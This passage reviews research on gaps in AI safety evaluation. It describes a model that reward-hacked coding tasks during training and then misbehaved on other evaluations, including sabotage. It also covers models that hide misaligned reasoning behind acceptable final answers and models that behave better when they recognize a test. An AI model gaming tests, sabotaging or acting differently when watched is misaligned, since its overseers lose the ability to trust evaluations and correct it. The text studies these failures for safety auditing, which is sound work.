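Kaplan also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved on six other evaluations, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on chat prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, which a screen made up entirely of chat prompts would have missed.

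In 40% to 80% of that model's misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer looked fine. A judge given only the final answers would have passed all of those responses. The same pattern made up less than 2% of the replies Kaplan checked, so reading the reasoning would have revealed little about the shift in Qwen.

Models can also often tell that they are being tested, and the research that Kaplan reviews suggests that larger models are better at it. It is less clear how much this affects their behavior. One group of researchers deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, while another found that reasoning models behave much the same after mentioning that they are being tested. Two AI judges rated how much Kaplan's own questions looked like tests, giving an average of 6 out of 7, but the most test-like questions showed shifts as large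 as the others. This is mildly reassuring about accidental drift, but it provides little evidence about models that hide their behavior on purpose, which Kaplan did not study.

A simple calculation shows why this error does not shrink with more data. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use but only 1% of the time when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of the test prompts. On the other prompts it behaves as it would in real use. Its measured rate will average

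0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%,

which is below the 2% baseline. With 500 prompts, the auditor would probably conclude that the model is ordinary. With 50,000, the measured rate would typically be more than three standard errors below the baseline, and the auditor would have strong statistical evidence that the model is safer than normal.

If a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, screening it again with similar prompts or a second judge would give the same result. Another training run might too, if the new model also recognizes the test. The auditor has to change the conditions instead, for example by using agent tasks, switching reasoning off or drawing prompts from real conversations. Each change could expose some hidden misbehavior, but a model that recognizes the new tests could pass them too.

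Developers already have to make decisions despite this gap in the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It makes the weaker claim that expected harm is low for unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

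Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They took on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and did not have the access to information that the announcement describes.

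The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it provides no new measurements of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The judgment that risk is low because the models' abilities are limited will also need revisiting with each more capable model, even if misbehavior rates in testing stay the same.
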